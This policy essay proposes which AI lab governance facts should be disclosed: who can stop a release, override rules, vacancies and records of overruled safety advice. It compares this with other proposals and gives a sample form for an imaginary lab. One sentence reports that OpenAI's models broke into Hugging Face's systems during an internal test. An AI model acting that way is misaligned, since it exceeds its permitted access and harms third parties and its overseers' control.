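Governance disclosure rules have also led companies to use standard wording. Britain's corporate governance code lets listed companies depart from its recommendations if they explain why. In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud examined 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. More companies followed the code over time, which suggests that having to explain departures may have had some effect. But companies that didn't follow it often gave shareholders standard explanations with little about their particular reasons. The study had no comparison group, so investor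 pressure might account for some of the increase in compliance.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post a yearly audit for racial and sex bias and to give applicants a notice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

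The employers without audits may not have broken the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and the investigators couldn't tell an employer that was ignoring the law from one that the law didn't cover. Illinois will give labs less room to exempt themselves from its audits, because fixed revenue and computing thresholds determine who must comply. But labs often keep their computing figures secret, so outsiders may still have trouble checking whether a smaller lab has passed the computing threshold.

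## Which governance facts should labs be required to publish?

Under the state laws, a lab can describe its safety governance in general terms without saying who can stop a release. A better rule would specify which facts labs must disclose and when. Some facts that could do harm if disclosed this week will be harmless in three months, and labs should share others only with people who have agreed to keep them confidential.

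### Three tests

Three tests can show whether a fact belongs on the list:

1. Would it change an informed outsider's view of who can stop a release?
2. Could publishing it cause harm that redaction or delay can't prevent?
3. Can someone verify it?

The first test keeps the list short by excluding facts that would change few readers' view of a safety committee, such as how often it meets. Many readers would think differently of the committee if they learned that the chief executive can dismiss its members. "Release" has to include wide use of a model inside the company, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

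The second test covers only the harm that remains after simple precautions, such as waiting to publish a model's review until the model is released, or leaving out the details of a working attack.

Embarrassment to a lab should not count as a harm that justifies keeping its rules secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings about poor governance confidential, because labs would then be less averse to scrutiny. That makes sense for an inspector's candid findings, but applying it to a lab's rules would give labs a stronger excuse to hide their rules the worse those rules were.

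The third test excludes claims that nobody can check, such as a statement that committee members feel free to object. A lab can instead report how many times members objected, which an evaluator with access to the records can check. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a lab's reports, but they think labs have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That is probably true for facts that many employees know, such as who signs off on a release, but it may be too optimistic for a conversation between two executives.

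A lab should immediately publish any fact that passes all three tests. If publishing a fact would do only temporary harm, the lab can wait until that risk has passed. If the harm would last but the fact is important, the lab should give it to regulators or evaluators. A lab can keep a fact private if publishing it would do lasting harm and tell outsiders little.

| Governance fact | Would it change an outsider's view? | Harm that redaction or delay can't prevent | Who can check it | Treatment |
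|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each body's existence and mandate | Yes | None likely | Anyone who can read the charter | Publish now |
| Members | Yes, if they depend on the executives | Threats against a member, in rare cases | Staff and the members themselves | Publish now |
| Members' financial ties | Yes, if they would profit from a launch | Some loss of privacy | An evaluator with share records | Publish now, in ranges |
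| Who appoints and removes members | Yes | None likely | Anyone who can read the charter | Publish now |
| Override and amendment rules | Yes | None likely | Anyone who can read the charter and related contracts | Publish now |
| Who makes the final decision on release and on internal use | Yes | None likely | An evaluator with signed approvals | Publish now |
| Vacancies | Yes, if votes could be close | None likely | Anyone who can compare the seats with the names | Publish now |
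| Rule changes | Yes | None likely | Anyone who can compare the versions | Publish before they take effect |
| Number of reviews and objections | Somewhat | Pressure on reviewers not to object | An evaluator with the body's records | Publish after a delay |
| Cases where someone overruled safety advice | Yes | Pressure on reviewers not to object | An evaluator with the advice and the decision | Tell regulators now; publish after a delay |
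| Summary of reasons for a decision | Somewhat | Little, with redactions | An evaluator with the full reasons | Publish after a delay |
| Full reasons and test evidence | Somewhat | Help for attackers or competitors | A regulator or evaluator | Regulators and evaluators only |
| Minutes and individual votes | Little, given the rest | Less frank debate | A court or regulator, in an investigation | Keep private |

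### Details that decide whether an item is useful

The item on overrides has to cover every way of changing a body's powers. In 2023, the powers of Anthropic's trust could be changed in three ways, according to the lawyers' account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees. Disclosing only one of these would be misleading.

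Labs would also have to disclose side agreements that affect a governing body's powers. loops notes that under an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate, certain matters needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or one director elected by investors. The list of those matters was in a secret agreement, so someone who read the certificate couldn't tell whether the requirement applied to safety decisions.

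Labs should have to publish a current list of their board members and trustees, because a vacancy can shift power without any change in the rules, as the empty seat on Anthropic's board did in 2026. Announcing appointments is not enough. Anthropic announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, but he was not among the four trustees in office at the time of the share sale.

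Labs already accept that financial ties matter. Anthropic's prospectus describes its trustees as "financially disinterested", and OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. Reporting a reviewer's stake as a range, such as "$1 million to $5 million in company shares", would give readers enough information without revealing the exact amount.

Labs should announce changes to a safety body's powers before they take effect. California requires labs to publish a change to their framework within 30 days of making it. A board could therefore remove a committee's veto, release the model the committee had blocked, and publish the change after customers had started using the model.

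The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, offers a good standard for summaries of reasons. Labs would publish regular reports on their models' risks, and these should let readers judge the level of risk much as someone who had seen everything would. A summary that leaves out the decisive evidence would fail this standard, even if every redaction had a good reason. Evaluators could then at least say that the public version was not enough to support the lab's conclusion.

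Labs should have to keep their minutes, so that a court or regulator could demand them after an accident, but they shouldn't have to publish them. The other items already show what a body decided and whether anyone overruled it, so the minutes would mostly add who said what. A lab could publish them after five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its meeting transcripts, but by then the models in question would probably be obsolete.

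### Names, overruled advice and dissents

To protect reviewers from harassment, a lab could publish only their job titles, which would show whether product managers outnumber safety researchers. But titles would not show that a reviewer had invested in a supplier, had worked for the chief executive, or had resigned in protest.

Labs should therefore publish the names of all permanent members, though not of every employee who runs a test. If a member faces a specific threat, a regulator could let the lab withhold the name and publish the person's job and financial ties instead. The regulator should decide because a lab could otherwise claim a threat whenever a name was inconvenient. This exception would not protect reviewers from all abuse, and some good candidates may refuse to serve.

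How often executives overrule a safety body is the best evidence of whether it has any influence. A charter may require them to "consider" its recommendations, but only the record shows what they do when a recommendation would delay a launch. The number of overrides can be misleading on its own, though. Suppose two labs each review 40 models. At one, the reviewers object six times and the chief executive overrules them once. At the other, the reviewers never object, so nobody overrules them. The second lab has fewer overrides, but its reviewers may have learned not to object. Labs should therefore publish the number of reviews and objections alongside the number of overrides.

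An override can also be reasonable. Reviewers may ask for a month of extra testing that would add little, and an executive who never disagreed with them would not be using any judgment. The lab should therefore be able to publish a short explanation with each override.

Timing is harder to settle. Regulators should hear about an override immediately. If the public heard on launch day, reviewers might face a public argument about their verdict before anyone knew how the model would behave. But a long delay would leave people using a model for months without knowing that the lab's safety staff had opposed its release. A quarterly report is a reasonable compromise. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. On the same schedule, the public would learn of an override within about three months of the model's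 release. If the lab never released the model, it could include the case in its totals without describing it.

This compromise is weaker where no regulator has the power to stop a release, because telling an official who can only collect information doesn't protect anyone during those three months. A state without this power should choose a shorter delay, perhaps 30 days, and accept some loss of candor.

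A dissent is a member's disagreement with the rest of the body, whether or not executives follow the body's advice. The public has good reason to know that a committee approved a model by three votes to two, but less reason to know who voted against it. A lab could publish the vote count and a summary of the minority's argument without naming anyone.

Anonymity gives dissenters little protection on a small committee. If one of three members dissents, a stranger has a one-in-three chance of guessing who it was, and colleagues will usually know. Publishing three months of dissents together would help a little. Members should also be free to sign their dissents, as long as they leave out dangerous details. Someone who believes a lab is about to make a catastrophic mistake may want the public to know who is warning them.

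### How other proposals compare

Under most published proposals, outsiders would learn more about how labs manage risk than about who has the final say. Charnock and colleagues list five governance questions for models that labs use internally: which uses the lab prohibits, how it governs its staff (including how employees report incidents), what worrying behavior it watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and who has access. A lab could answer all five without revealing who approved a model's internal use or who could have overruled that person.

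They also pick four questions from their list as priorities, because the answers would be valuable and fairly easy to give. Only the one about worrying behavior comes from the governance questions. This focus is reasonable for people trying to estimate how dangerous an internal model is, but less helpful for judging whether anyone would stop its use.

In California's broader expert report, Bommasani and colleagues identify gaps in what labs disclose about their data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing and post-release effects. Their principles don't specify which facts about decision-makers labs should publish, partly because the report deliberately avoids arguing for or against any particular law.

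*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), by the law professors Fan and Nguyen, proposes that state corporate law require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors with expertise in the subject. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require regular audits. It is modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees at listed companies. Those companies must disclose any committee members who aren't independent and explain how they find candidates for the board.

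Their proposal would give every lab a recognizable committee with a known minimum of independence. But the committee would have no power to stop a release, so the full board could ignore its advice. They also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for startup investors, might keep the public list of candidates, which could make the committee seem less independent of people who profit from launches. The comparison with listed companies also has limits. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

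In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a more skeptical report, *Public Good or Private Gain?* In it, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, a conventional company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. According to the report's announcement, *Coming Soon*, the proposed remedies include shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

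If Lévesque is right, publishing a lab's structure would reveal little about how the lab will behave. Lévesque's "all" is probably too strong, since OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1, although protecting its reputation may also have been good business. A regular record of overruled advice would help settle the argument. If executives nearly always overrode objections that threatened a launch date and accepted the rest, that would be good evidence for Lévesque's view.

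Labs have made their own proposals. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, would require a lab's safety framework to name the officer responsible for it, explain how the lab can change it and describe how employees can raise concerns. Anthropic argued in an accompanying article, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, that a law would stop labs from later withdrawing what they disclose voluntarily. That is an advantage because several companies have withdrawn information they once published.

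By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". The *Advanced AI Framework* would require independent evaluators to review each lab's risk report and say publicly whether they disagree with it and whether the redactions were appropriate. It asks for little more on governance facts than the 2025 version did. Labs would still name an accountable officer and explain how they change their frameworks. They would also have to set out how they make decisions about development and deployment, but a general description might satisfy that requirement, as it does in California.

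The officer accountable for a framework may not be the person who decides on a release. Anthropic also proposes that evaluators disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats, but does not propose the same for the people inside a lab who approve its models. Those people usually have much more money at stake than evaluators do.

In June, OpenAI (2026) listed the safety, security and accountability of frontier models among its policy priorities. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonized rules on lab transparency and accountability, and support for independent assessments. Its detailed proposals were about cybersecurity.

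The table compares the proposals that are specific enough to set against the thirteen-item list.

| Proposal | Would the public know who decides? | Would it know who can overrule them? | Would it learn of overruled advice? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | No | No | No | Regulators and trusted evaluators see sensitive details |
| Fan and Nguyen | Partly; each startup would have a safety committee, but it would only advise | No | No | Periodic audits |
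| Anthropic, 2025 | Partly; the lab names an accountable officer | No | No | Attorney general can seek penalties |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Partly; the lab names an accountable officer and describes how it decides | No | No | Evaluators publish reviews of risk reports |
| Thirteen-item list | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Evaluators compare records with decisions |

### When the formal rules mislead

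A lab could answer every question truthfully and still leave outsiders mistaken about who has power. OpenAI's directors had the formal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but Fan and Nguyen point out that employees wrote in their protest letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Outsiders could not have learned from an accurate description of the board's powers that a major investor could offer to hire the whole company.

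Formal rules often reveal more than skeptics expect, although no disclosure form can capture every source of informal power. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, showed who could overrule the trust. Outsiders can also compare the rules with the record. If a committee has never used its veto, and executives have repeatedly overruled the staff who advise the committee, readers can reasonably doubt that the veto works.

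Labs may also answer a publication requirement with standard phrases. *Corporate AI Governance* (2026), from the Canadian AI research consortium IVADO, reports that 87 percent of the companies in the TSX 60, an index of large Canadian firms, said in 2026 that their boards directly oversaw AI, up from 58 percent the year before. Yet few gave details of what they were doing about the risks. Saying that the board oversees AI takes almost no effort, so the increase may reflect a change in wording more than in oversight.

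The best defense against boilerplate is to ask questions with short, definite answers, such as "How many directors must agree to override the safety committee?" rather than "Describe your internal governance practices." If a lab has no rule, it should have to write "none" instead of leaving a blank. Explanations will remain vague, because nobody can reduce a reason to a number. Even so, Mowshowitz found parts that mattered in a prospectus that was mostly boilerplate.

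Charnock and colleagues warn that if labs have to publish what they learn about their own governance, they may stop examining it closely. Most of the thirteen items don't carry this risk because they are facts a lab can hardly avoid knowing, such as who sits on its committee. But a lab could lower its count of objections by holding fewer reviews, so it should also have to publish the number of reviews, even when that number is zero.

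Charnock and colleagues also worry that labs will point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own. Some probably will, but employees and critics could use the same forms to point to competitors with stronger governance.

### Which developers should have to file?

Small developers have less to disclose but also fewer people to handle the paperwork. Fan and Nguyen admit that a mandatory committee would cost startups money they need to build models, but argue that safety is important enough to justify the expense. A disclosure rule is much cheaper than a committee of three outside experts, and a lab could take most of the required information from documents it should already have.

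Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come when a lab first sets up its system, but they did not measure these costs. Checking the record of reviews and overrides would also require paying an evaluator.

A size threshold would spare most small companies. Anthropic's 2026 proposal covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test closes a gap in California's law. A company that spent $2 billion a year on research but had nothing to sell yet would escape most of that law's duties, even though it might be building the most dangerous model.

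Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend ways to adjust them over time. Lawmakers could also give developers below the threshold a shorter form, which might ask only who makes the final release decision and who can overrule that person. Even a company of ten people could answer both questions in two sentences.

### A completed form

Tarnbrook AI is an imaginary lab that develops frontier models. The table shows what it might publish in April 2027 for the first three months of the year. A real form would list the members' names.

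| Question | Tarnbrook's answer |
|---|---|
| Which bodies review safety, and what can they do? | The Review Group, made up of nine employees, advises on releases and internal use. The Safety Committee, made up of directors, can block a release. |
| Who are the members? | All nine members of the Review Group and both current members of the Safety Committee (names attached) |
| What financial ties do they have? | All nine employees own company shares. One committee member owns none, and the other owns $1 million to $5 million. |
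| Who appoints and removes them? | The chief executive appoints and can dismiss members of the Review Group. The board appoints committee members for two years and can remove them early only for misconduct. |
| Who can override a block? | Five of the seven directors. The founders elect four directors, and other stockholders elect three. |
| Who can change the committee's powers? | Four of the seven directors, with 30 days' public notice. No side agreements. |
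| Who makes the final decision on release? | The chief executive, unless the committee blocks it |
| Who makes the final decision on internal use? | The head of research. The committee cannot block it. |
| Are there vacancies? | One of the committee's three seats, since January 12. Blocking a release still takes two votes. |
| Did any rules change? | Yes. From February 3, the minimum time for a review fell from 14 days to seven. |
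| How many reviews and objections were there? | Twelve reviews and three objections by the Review Group |
| Did anyone overrule safety advice? | Once. The Review Group asked for two more weeks of testing on a coding model. The chief executive released it on February 20. |
| Why? | The chief executive judged that existing safeguards covered the remaining risk. The evaluator has the full reasons. |
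| What did the outside evaluator find? | Signed approvals for 11 of the 12 reviews. The lab could not find one for an internal deployment. |

Under Tarnbrook's amendment rule, the founders' four directors can take away the committee's power to block anything if they give 30 days' notice, so they have the final say on any release that can wait a month. The override rule alone makes the committee look fairly strong, because those four directors need a fifth vote to reverse a block. A lab that published the override rule but kept the amendment rule secret would mislead its readers, even if everything it published was true.

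The vacancy also matters. Suppose each committee member independently has a 60 percent chance of voting to block a dangerous model. With three members, the chance that at least two vote to block it is 65 percent. With only two members, both have to agree, and the chance falls to 36 percent. The effect might be smaller in practice because real members influence one another, but the board could still weaken the committee considerably by being slow to fill the seat.

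Internal use is the largest gap. The head of research can approve it alone, and the committee has no say. The only missing approval was also for an internal deployment, so a regulator who reads these answers has good reason to ask for the records of that deployment.

The form doesn't show why the committee let the coding model go ahead in February. Its two members may have agreed with the chief executive, or one may have wanted to block the release and failed to persuade the other. Or nobody may have told them about the Review Group's request. A journalist could put these possibilities to the members by name, and an attorney general who suspected that the committee never heard about the request would know which decision to investigate.
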